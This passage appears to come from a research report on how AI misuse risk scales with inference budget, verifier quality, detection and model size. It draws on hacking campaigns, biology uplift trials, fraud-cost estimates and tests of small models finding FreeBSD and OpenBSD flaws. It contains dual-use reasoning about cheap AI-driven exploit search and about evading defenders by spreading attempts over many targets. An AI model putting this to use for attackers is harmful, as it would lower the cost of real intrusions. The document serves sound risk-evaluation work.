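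A lower price also makes more organisations worth attacking. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that "attacker scarcity" has protected many organisations, because the few skilled attackers chose valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees might have weak defences and still face little risk of an expert attack, but it may become worth attacking if the expert work becomes cheap. This can happen well before a model can carry out a whole attack alone. A model that does only the slow and difficult steps could lower the price for a person who does the rest, but it would fail a test that counts only complete attacks.

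A campaign in August 2026 suggests that some attackers already work this way. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that one operator used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to attack a type of print-management server common in schools and offices. The first break-in came less than four hours after the operator started. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries, about half of them schools. A cheap model is not necessarily small, as DeepSeek V4 Flash shows.

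An attack can do far more damage than it costs the attacker. A single incident can cost a business millions of dollars, according to CSIS's *Who Pays?*. The victim's loss is a better guide to how much an evaluator should spend on testing than to what an attacker would pay, because the attacker doesn't receive all of it. Irregular thinks spending on testing should be in proportion to the possible damage.

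### Harms that need volume

In all of these hacking examples, the attacker searches for something that works, such as a flaw or an exploit. Most attempts can fail because one success may be enough. For fraud and disinformation, the attacker instead needs many messages, images or calls that are each good enough, and every additional one may do a little more harm.

The difference affects how much extra inference helps the attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If the harm depends on a search, the attacker cares about pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. This chance can't exceed 100%, and once the attacker has a working exploit, finding it again adds nothing. If the harm depends on volume, the expected number of victims is *p* × *k*, which keeps growing as long as there are new people to reach. If *p* is 1%, a search with 1,000 attempts will almost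 certainly succeed, and a fraud campaign with the same number of attempts will have about 10 victims. Increasing the attempts to 10,000 barely improves the search's chance of success but raises the expected number of fraud victims to about 100.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much computing power is needed for harms that depend on volume: disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. It is one of the few studies directly about small models, as it looks only at those with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

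Puri began with real campaigns, such as automated disinformation around the Brexit referendum and a business scam that cost companies millions of dollars, so there was no need to guess how large a harmful campaign would be. For each campaign, Puri listed the pieces of text, images and audio that a model would have to produce over a certain time. Puri then measured the computing needed for each kind of output on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and added up the totals. Because model size, message length and image quality could all vary, Puri ran the calculation many times with different values to get a range.

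For most of the campaigns, a single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would cover even the upper estimates for every campaign, and they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Common legitimate uses, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems, needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. Puri concludes that governments could not prevent these campaigns by restricting access to computing without also disrupting a lot of ordinary work.

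A rough calculation shows why so little hardware is enough. A computer that generates 50 tokens per second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, enough for some 8,600 messages of 500 tokens each. That is more than one person could send by hand, and the attacker would probably run short of accounts, addresses or people to answer replies before running short of computing power.

Puri's study estimates the cost of producing the campaign material but does not establish that the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models of this size are good enough to carry them out, but expects that they soon will be if they aren't already. Calculating a cost per success would also require knowing how many people the material would deceive.

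Some evidence suggests that small models can do parts of this work. Puri cites an experiment in which open-weight models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other experiments he cites, people were only about 60% accurate at identifying deepfake images from a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters and synthetic speech from lightweight models. Persuading or deceiving someone in a study is easier than running a fraud, which may require a long conversation and getting the victim to send money. An experiment on political messages is also weak evidence of how well a fake phone call from a relative would work.

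For these harms, a test with thousands of attempts at the same task would add little. An evaluator needs to know how often an ordinary output succeeds with an ordinary victim, and a moderate number of trials can measure that. If 2% of messages in a realistic trial deceive someone, the evaluator can multiply to estimate how many people a million messages would deceive, as long as the later recipients are similar and haven't been warned. An attacker could still use extra inference to improve each message, for instance by researching the recipient or rejecting weak drafts. But the same computing could generate more messages instead, so the relevant budget per message is the one that yields the most victims per dollar.

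The two kinds of harm can also occur in one attack. In the print-server campaign, the agents first had to search for working exploits and then used them against hundreds of organisations, which spread the cost of the search across all the victims. A small model that could not find an exploit might still do the repetitive part of such a campaign if a larger model or a person supplied one.

### Expensive attacks that are worth the price

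The main objection to judging risk by cost is that a low average cost can draw attention to common, cheap attacks and away from rare ones that do far more damage. Suppose one attack costs $200 and causes $10,000 of damage, while another costs $50,000 and causes $1 billion. Ranking by cost puts the first at the top, but 1,000 such attacks cause $10 million of damage in total, a hundredth of what one attack of the second kind does.

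Computer worms are a realistic example. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* studies worms that spread from machine to machine and destroy data, and finds that the main obstacle to building one is obtaining an "elite exploit". Such an exploit works against widely used software without the victim doing anything, and gives the attacker extensive control. The study estimates that if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop these exploits, the added damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Even at $1 million each, the exploits would cost little compared with that damage.

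An evaluator also can't assume that people carry out only profitable attacks. A worm that destroys data may earn its maker nothing, so the formula from Carlini and colleagues would give it a negative value. Someone might still release it for political or military reasons, or out of malice. The worm study therefore estimates attackers' willingness separately from their ability. For harms like these, an evaluator has to ask who could pay for the attack, even if no purely commercial attacker would.

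Irregular accepts that its metric does not suit every attacker. It suits those who have many possible targets, can retry and face few consequences when they fail. A skilled group attacking one well-defended live system may care more about its chance of success in the first few attempts than about computing costs. An attack with a 1% success rate at $1 per run costs $100 per success on average, but if defenders notice the first failure and block further attempts, the attacker has only a 1% chance of success.

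Evaluators can take these objections into account without returning to a default or maximal budget. They can report the cost per success for each task, state how much damage a success could do, and test longer on the tasks where that damage is greatest. A task that an attacker would pay $1 million to complete needs more than a $100 test, even if every other task in the benchmark is cheap to solve.

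## Whether the attacker can check results and try again

A cost per success is meaningful only if the attacker can recognise a success and can keep trying after failures. When both conditions hold, a large inference budget can turn a small chance of success into a near certainty; otherwise, most of the extra attempts are wasted. Wei and colleagues argue for generous budgets from the example of hacking, where both conditions often hold. In biology, often neither holds, and that is where OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b found its flattest results.

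### The ceiling an imperfect verifier sets

Suppose that one attempt is right with probability *p*, and that the attacker's verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The formula does not include the number of attempts. If *p* is 1% and *f* is 5%, the result is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%. The attacker will find the first acceptable answer after about 17 attempts on average, and that answer has a 17% chance of being right. After 17,000 attempts, the attacker will have about 1,000 acceptable answers, each still with a 17% chance of being right.

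| Success rate of one attempt | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 36% |

The effect is largest for weak models, because an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if *f* is below roughly *p*. A verifier that also rejects right answers lowers the ceiling further, from 17% to 9% in the earlier example if it rejects half of them.

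The ceiling applies to each accepted answer, so an attacker who can try several in the real world will do better. Three accepted answers at 17% each give a 42% chance that at least one works, compared with 3% for three unfiltered ones. Better checking also helps, since a second verifier with the same 5% error rate but independent errors would cut *f* to 0.25% and raise the ceiling to 80%. A second verifier that accepted the same wrong answers would add nothing, which is a problem for an attacker who uses one small model both to write answers and to judge them.

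### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the first full account of this limit for weak models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They used two sets of simple programming exercises. Each exercise came with a few basic tests, and any program that passed them was accepted. They then ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set of hidden tests to find out which ones worked. Most models made at least 200 attempts per exercise on one set and 50 on the other. The models ranged from Code Llama 7B, which is small, to GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model of undisclosed size.

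Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. This happens whenever the strong model's first answer is more likely to be right than the weak model's accepted answer. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the exercises less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. Even without this explanation, the formula predicts part of the pattern, since a lower *p* reduces the ceiling at any given *f*. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests.

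They also gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted program a penalty of between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above zero, the best number of attempts was often below 10 even though computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. More attempts mostly add answers to hard exercises, and these answers are the most likely to be wrong. For example, a model might have a 50% success rate on one exercise and 0.1% on another, with a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers. After one attempt at each exercise, about 87% of accepted answers are right on average. If the attacker keeps going until both exercises have an accepted answer, the figure falls to about 49%.

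How far this applies to misuse depends on how much the attacker loses by acting on a wrong answer. At *p* = 1% and *f* = 5%, acting on an accepted answer is worthwhile only if the loss from a failure is less than about a fifth of the gain from a success. A company that ships faulty software may well lose more than that, but someone testing an exploit on their own computer loses almost nothing.

Later work mostly supports the idea that the value of retrying depends on the verifier. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues treat hacking tasks as having perfect verifiers, so the main limit on repeated sampling is how much the attempts differ. AISI found that extra compute helped most where agents can check their work and helped little on HealthBench, but it lists the reason as an open question. The cleanest comparison comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who found that resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last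 Exam helped far more when the model was told which were wrong.

### Software on the attacker's own computer

An attacker who looks for flaws in a downloaded program can run each candidate attack and see whether it works. A failed attempt uses only computing power, and nobody else notices it. These are the conditions under which very large inference budgets help. AISI reports that on an Epoch AI benchmark where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

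Checking whether an attack works can cost money, though. In Epoch AI's Firefox study, preparation cost far more than the successful attacks, partly because the team had to build a realistic environment in which to try them. The check can also miss problems, because an exploit that works on the attacker's copy may fail on a victim's computer with different settings. Both problems are worse for an attacker with little skill, and a small model can help less with them than a large one can.

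### Live networks

An intruder usually knows whether a break-in worked. The difficulty is that failures can be noticed. Suppose that defenders catch each failed attempt with probability *d*, and that being caught once ends the attack for good. The chance of ever getting in is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

This is the verifier formula with *d* in place of *f*, so the table above applies here too. With a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 5% chance of detection per failure, the attacker gets in 17% of the time, even with an unlimited budget. The attack has a 95% chance of ending in either success or detection within about 50 attempts. If nobody is watching, at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

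Experiments from 2026 suggest that active defence changes more than *d*. The AI defender that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built looks for traces that repeated attempts tend to leave, such as failed logins, network scans and unauthorised programs. It can then block traffic, isolate machines or change passwords. Changing a password can undo the attacker's progress, which also lowers *p* for later attempts. The defender can also set up decoy services. An attacker who breaks into a decoy may mistake it for a success, so even in hacking, attackers cannot always tell whether an attempt worked.

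These defences stopped the attacker completely only on the smaller networks, and the defender had the help of a full description of the network, administrator passwords and, on some of the ranges, a 30-minute head start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider it realistic that defenders know their own network better than an intruder does. They compared defended networks with undefended ones, rather than few attempts with many, so their results are only indirect evidence about the value of retrying.

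Time to detection would be a more direct measure. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI model imitates five known hacking groups against an AI defender on two cyber ranges. The researchers record how long the defender takes to notice each attacker and what gave the attacker away. If detection takes 20 minutes and each attempt takes five, the attacker gets about four attempts, and an evaluator could allow the model the same number. AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't provide a detection time because nobody was there to respond.

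Alerts also do little at the many small organisations that have nobody to read them. An attacker who will accept any victim can start again elsewhere after being detected. If the attacker has a 17% chance of getting into each of ten similar organisations, and the defenders do not warn each other, the chance of getting into at least one is about 84%. So detection greatly reduces the value of a large inference budget against one well-defended target, but reduces it much less against many poorly defended ones.

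### Biology and the laboratory

Biological results take longer to check because somebody has to do an experiment. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have succeeded because checking takes almost no time or money. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the result may answer only part of the question.

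The best evidence on what AI adds for novices comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Of the participants, 76 had internet access, and the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. None of these was a small open-weight model.

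Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Such help matters when attempts are expensive, because it makes each one more likely to succeed.

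Within the AI group, the amount of inference participants used, measured in tokens per session, did not predict success at growing cells. The odds ratio was 1.39, where 1 would mean no relationship, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial benefit is still possible. Participants also chose how much to use, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

More importantly, nobody in the trial used much inference by the standards of hacking tests. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which is less than AISI allows for a single attempt at a short hacking task. The trial is therefore evidence that more conversation with a chatbot does not clearly help a novice, but it provides very little evidence about an agent that works on a problem for days. It does illustrate the limit on physical retries. If a task's result takes a day to come back,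 a person can get at most about 40 rounds of feedback in eight weeks, however much computing they have.

Some of the failures came from bad plans rather than poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND. One task had a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the first part of that step right, but the reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan going into their last laboratory attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which is 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice.

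The 41% is an upper estimate of what the other participants could have done with a correct plan, because the people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, a computer can sometimes catch this kind of planning mistake, so a model that used more inference to check its plan might have saved a participant weeks of useless work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a repeat of the trial could find a larger benefit.

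Results from computer-based tests have always looked more alarming than those from laboratory work. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tests as novices without it, though the models alone often did better than novices using them. These tests have a marking scheme for checking answers, which someone working in a laboratory doesn't have.

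An attacker might use a model as the verifier, having it read the results of an experiment and decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five frontier agents 20 decisions from real laboratory records and compared their choices with the laboratory's. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got the same score, though GPT-6 Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Claude Opus 5.5 took 35. This is only weak evidence that working longer does not help here, because the models differ. One-sentence hints improved the agents' choices, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not apply it. Reading raw results is also hard, because ordinary laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI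 agents handle everyday wet-lab science* sets out to test how well agents deal with these.

Repeated attempts can work in biology when the goal is easy to measure. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, a closed model of undisclosed size, had improved a common laboratory technique over repeated rounds of experiments. The technique has few components and a clear numerical measure of success. People also disagree about how much practice a malicious novice would need. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. If they are right, an attacker may not need many physical attempts, which makes a low limit on retries less reassuring.

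### Fraud and persuasion

A fraudster can check whether a message worked by seeing whether the target replies or pays, but a single reply is little evidence that one message is better than another. To reliably tell a 2% response rate from a 3% one, the fraudster would need to send each version to nearly 4,000 people. A large operation reaches that many anyway, and most ignored messages don't hurt the sender, although reports and blocked accounts eventually do.

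The attacker's scarce resource is people to contact, so generating a thousand drafts for one recipient would help only if the model could predict which draft will deceive them. A model that judges how persuasive messages are is an imperfect verifier, and nobody can measure its error rate without real responses. Feedback on political persuasion is even worse, because shares and comments show that people noticed a message but not that they changed their minds.

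### Which assessments need a large budget

| Kind of misuse | What shows that an attempt worked | Cost of a failure | What a test should assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in downloaded software | Running the attack on a copy | Computing | Hundreds of attempts or more, and long runs |
| Breaking into one defended network | Gaining access, unless it is a decoy | Possible detection | Extensive practice on copies, then one or a few long attempts |
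| Breaking into any of many weak networks | Gaining access | Usually little | Many attempts, spread over many targets |
| Planning biological work | Sometimes a calculation, otherwise an experiment | A wasted experiment if a mistake gets through | A large budget for steps that a computer can check |
| Carrying out biological work | An experiment | Days of work and materials | Few attempts, with good advice at each one |
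| Fraud and persuasion | Victims' responses | Little per message | A moderate number of ordinary outputs, tested on people |

An attacker with only one chance to break into a network, or a novice with time for only ten experiments, can still let a model reason for much longer before each attempt. Evaluators of biological risk therefore have good reason to test long reasoning runs on planning and troubleshooting, even if they have little reason to count one correct answer in 300 tries as a success.

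The choice of verifier matters more for small models, because their success rates on dangerous tasks are usually low. Hundreds of attempts improve a low success rate more than a high one if the check is reliable, but if it is unreliable, nearly all the accepted answers will be wrong. An evaluator can test the checker an attacker would probably use, such as the small model itself, by having it grade answers known to be wrong. If it accepts none of 300, its false-acceptance rate *f* is below about 1% at 95% confidence. If it accepts 60 of them, only about one in 20 accepted answers from a model with a 1% success rate will be right, and a larger sampling budget will not improve that proportion.

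## Whether weaker models stop improving before they reach the dangerous tasks

More attempts can make up for a low success rate but not for a rate of zero, so even a reliable verifier is useless if the model never produces a right answer.

In an Oxford master's thesis, Bradley Brown (2025) gives evidence that weak models can catch up. The share of problems that a model solved at least once often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in samples, over four orders of magnitude. On every task Brown studied where a program could check the answers, Llama-8b, a small open-weight model, did better with repeated sampling than GPT-4o did in one attempt. But GPT-4o could have retried too, so the comparison does not show which model would get further with the same number of attempts.

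### What a tenfold cut in training costs

An attacker who relies on a weaker model is replacing training compute with inference compute. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how far several techniques allow this. With repeated sampling and a filter, a model trained with a tenth of the compute could perform as well if it used about 30 times as much inference compute. Combining techniques could make up for 100 to 1,000 times less training compute. They expected much more substitution on tasks where results are easy to check and failures do no harm, and named hacking as a possible example. On such tasks, a million times more inference compute might make up for 1,000 times less training compute.

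Their rule of thumb is that each technique cuts either training or inference compute by a factor of about ten, but raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more training.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked the rule against newer models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had proposed an international limit on training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla studied, as part of a MIRI fellowship, whether developers could get around it with heavy inference. Ruiloba Portilla sorted runs with public scores on four benchmarks into eight bands by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. Using more tokens brought diminishing returns for models from every half-year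 period. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any token budget. Newer models also scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores peaked.

Ruiloba Portilla reports that saving one factor of ten in training costs about 1.4 factors of ten in inference, or 25 times as much. The token counts behind this figure give a lower number. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300:

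log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) ≈ 1.16

The weaker models therefore needed about 14 times as many tokens, or roughly 1.2 factors of ten. Both figures fall within the range of one to two that Ruiloba Portilla attributes to Villalobos and Atkinson, but they lead to very different budgets when the gap in training is large:

| Training compute the weaker model lacks | Extra inference at 1.16 | Extra inference at 1.4 | Extra inference at 2 |
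|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 14 times | 25 times | 100 times |
| 100 times | 210 times | 630 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 3,000 times | 16,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

An attacker with only a few tasks may be able to afford even a large multiple of the tokens a strong model needs. If a strong model needs 10,000 tokens for a task, 3,000 times as many is 30 million, which costs about 36 cents at the list price AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The more important limit is how far extra tokens can make up for a weaker model before they stop helping. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts that range at "often a few orders of magnitude".

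Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus are weak evidence about where that limit lies for an attacker. Each curve joins the best scores of different models, so it does not show how one model's score changes as its budget grows. The budgets are also small. If the GPQA token counts are totals for the whole benchmark, as the dataset's labels suggest, they come to roughly 560 and 8,000 tokens for each of its 198 questions. The data also come from single runs, so the analysis leaves out repeated sampling and filtering, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. An attacker with a good verifier would probably use that method first.

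### A small model and its larger sibling

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because the company released them together. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, took about nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, which is small by this report's definition. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's score rose between its low and high reasoning settings, relative to the increase in tokens. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more.

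Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models make better use of extra tokens on harder tasks, while smaller ones benefit more on easier tasks. Dangerous tasks tend to be hard, so if the pattern holds for them, a small model's performance would level off on the tasks that matter most. But each model's slope, which measures how much its score rises with more tokens, comes from just two data points, and the ratio of the slopes is very sensitive to small errors. If the smaller model had gained one point and the larger one five, for example, one more point for the smaller model would have halved the ratio.

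OpenAI's own scores look more favourable to the small model, which gained more points than gpt-oss-120b from longer thinking in mathematics, science and software repair. But the larger model ended close to 100% in mathematics, so it had less room to improve there. These results therefore do not rule out a widening gap on harder problems.

### Large open-weight models on hacking tests

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models used tasks closer to those that worry governments, though the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are not small. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt at 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, which ranged from technically minded novices to experts with over ten years' experience. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5.

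AISI also tested models on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. So on short tasks, a twentyfold increase in budget did not appear to leave the open-weight models behind closed models a few months older. The newest frontier models may gain more from large budgets.

Both open-weight models did relatively worse on AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, with 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not reach the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was behind the frontier even when it came out. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. The open-weight models' price advantage held on short tasks as well as on the range:

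| Model | Weights | 100-million-token range run | Short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | $12.50 |

An attacker could make 71 range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Whether the extra runs help depends on why the model's runs stop. They don't help if every run fails at a step the model cannot do.

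Kimi K3, a newer and very large open-weight model, got further on the same network. A joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that it performed well below the leading US models. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yet one of its ten runs completed the whole attack, which the average alone would not show. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the network was deliberately vulnerable and that the testers gave the model its initial access.

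The same assessment included 41 tasks based on flaws in the browser engine V8. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while most of the leading US models did so in about 20 tasks. If testers made one attempt at each task, Kimi K3's average success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

### Small models and the flaws credited to Mythos

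In spring 2026, security researchers argued over a more direct test of small models. Anthropic had announced that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades, and two of these flaws became test cases. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker overflow a fixed block of memory and take over the machine. The other was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, that let an attacker crash the machine, but only by combining mistakes that are mostly harmless on their own.

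*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic found the vulnerabilities. Each agent got the project's source code, a working copy to experiment on and a short request to find a vulnerability. Agents started from different files, beginning with those the model rated most likely to contain flaws. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

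The security company AISLE then gave the same flaws to cheaper models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reports that all eight models tested, including gpt-oss-20b, found the FreeBSD flaw. They had a much easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave each model only the faulty function, with an explanation of what it did and where its data came from, and each model answered once, without tools. For OpenBSD the prompt also contained a hint about numbers wrapping around when they grow too large, which was one of the mistakes involved. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort tested that as well:

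| Model | Parameters | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Judged the corrected code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 runs | C |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− |

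Several of these models report the FreeBSD flaw whether or not it is there, so their success on it is little evidence by itself that they can detect it. Only gpt-oss-120b, which is not a small model, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what the models would do in an unaided search. He argues that a good scaffold would narrow the search for them, and AISLE sells such a system.

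Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, objected on his blog, antirez, that more attempts cannot replace a better model. He argues that after enough runs, a model searching for bugs has explored every line of thought it is inclined to follow. Further runs only repeat these, so the limit becomes the model's intelligence. In a brute-force search for a number that satisfies some condition, by contrast, every try has a chance, so whoever has more computing power eventually wins. Sanfilippo tested gpt-oss-120b on the OpenBSD code and concluded that weak models report suspicious-looking details without understanding how they combine. Somewhat stronger models invent fewer problems, so they may report nothing at all. He does not say in the post how many times he ran the model.

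*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from another security company, Semgrep, removed the hints. It tested three closed models and two that Semgrep counts as open source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, with eight runs each. None of the five is known to be small. No model fully identified either flaw in any run when given the whole file. They did better when given only the faulty OpenBSD function. Across those 40 runs, they mentioned the missing check 32 times but the wraparound only four times. Fort's hint had supplied the wraparound, the part that models were least likely to notice.

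Those four runs are also evidence against the strongest form of Sanfilippo's argument. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each named every component in one of eight runs, and DeepSeek R1 did so twice, though once it concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep scored the answers partly by keywords, so some may reflect the pattern-matching that Sanfilippo describes. Still, these models do seem to reach the explanation on rare occasions, at least when someone has already found the right function.

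### From one function to a whole system

In *System Over Model*, Fort next tested whether cheap models could do without that help, using a simple scanner that goes through a codebase one file at a time. A model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws with the help of worked examples, and then reviews each finding over several rounds. The scanner never runs the code. Given the full 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-20b found the flaw in two of three runs and did not report it in the corrected version. Qwen3-32B found it in one of three runs. The extra review seems to have stopped the false alarms that gpt-oss-20b raised when it answered only once.

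With GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest closed model at the time, the scanner went through about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with help from coding assistants, and some were real, including a memory flaw about 26 years old. The weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. But the findings still needed skilled review, and Fort does not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw again. The scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had discovered earlier in the encryption library OpenSSL.

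The best evidence on models that are actually small comes from *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent repeat in which clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, once with gpt-oss-20b and once with Gemma 4 31B. Both models missed the known flaw. Gemma reported a safety check that the code did not contain, and gpt-oss-20b marked the flaw valid in only one of three review rounds, which was not enough to keep it. When clearbluejar repeated the failed stages, Gemma found the flaw in 17 of 17 runs and gpt-oss-20b kept it in 11 of 14, so the single run had understated what both models could do.

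Retrying did not solve the problem of false alarms. Gemma's original scan produced 30 findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the one clearbluejar was looking for. At that rate per line of code, a scan of the whole kernel would produce more than 10,000 findings. In an extra stage, the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw, which cut the 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar supplied the known flaw, this stage kept it in all five trials. The whole project cost about $12.

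An attacker could avoid much of this sorting by testing each finding on a running copy of the program. Carlini and colleagues did this with a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox this way were real. But the model must first write an input that triggers the flaw, and none of the experiments with small models tested whether they could. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that a more elaborate scaffold reproduced Mythos Preview's discoveries with two closed models and with GLM-5.1, which is open-weight but not small.

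### Rarely solved or never solved

A benchmark average from single attempts doesn't show whether a model would solve more tasks if given more attempts. A model that always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the others scores 20% with one attempt and 20% with ten, while a model with a 20% chance on every task rises from 20% to 89%. Evaluators therefore need to run each task several times and publish the results for each task.

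Testing a model once on each of many targets does not show whether it could succeed on one target after many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 once on each of about 7,000 entry points to open-source projects, and it never gained full control of a program, the most severe of five outcomes. Mythos Preview did so on ten of them. The result shows that such successes are very rare for Opus 4.6 on average, but it does not show whether Opus 4.6 would succeed on one of those ten targets after 300 attempts. When the team tested it repeatedly on known Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, an ability that a short test would usually miss.

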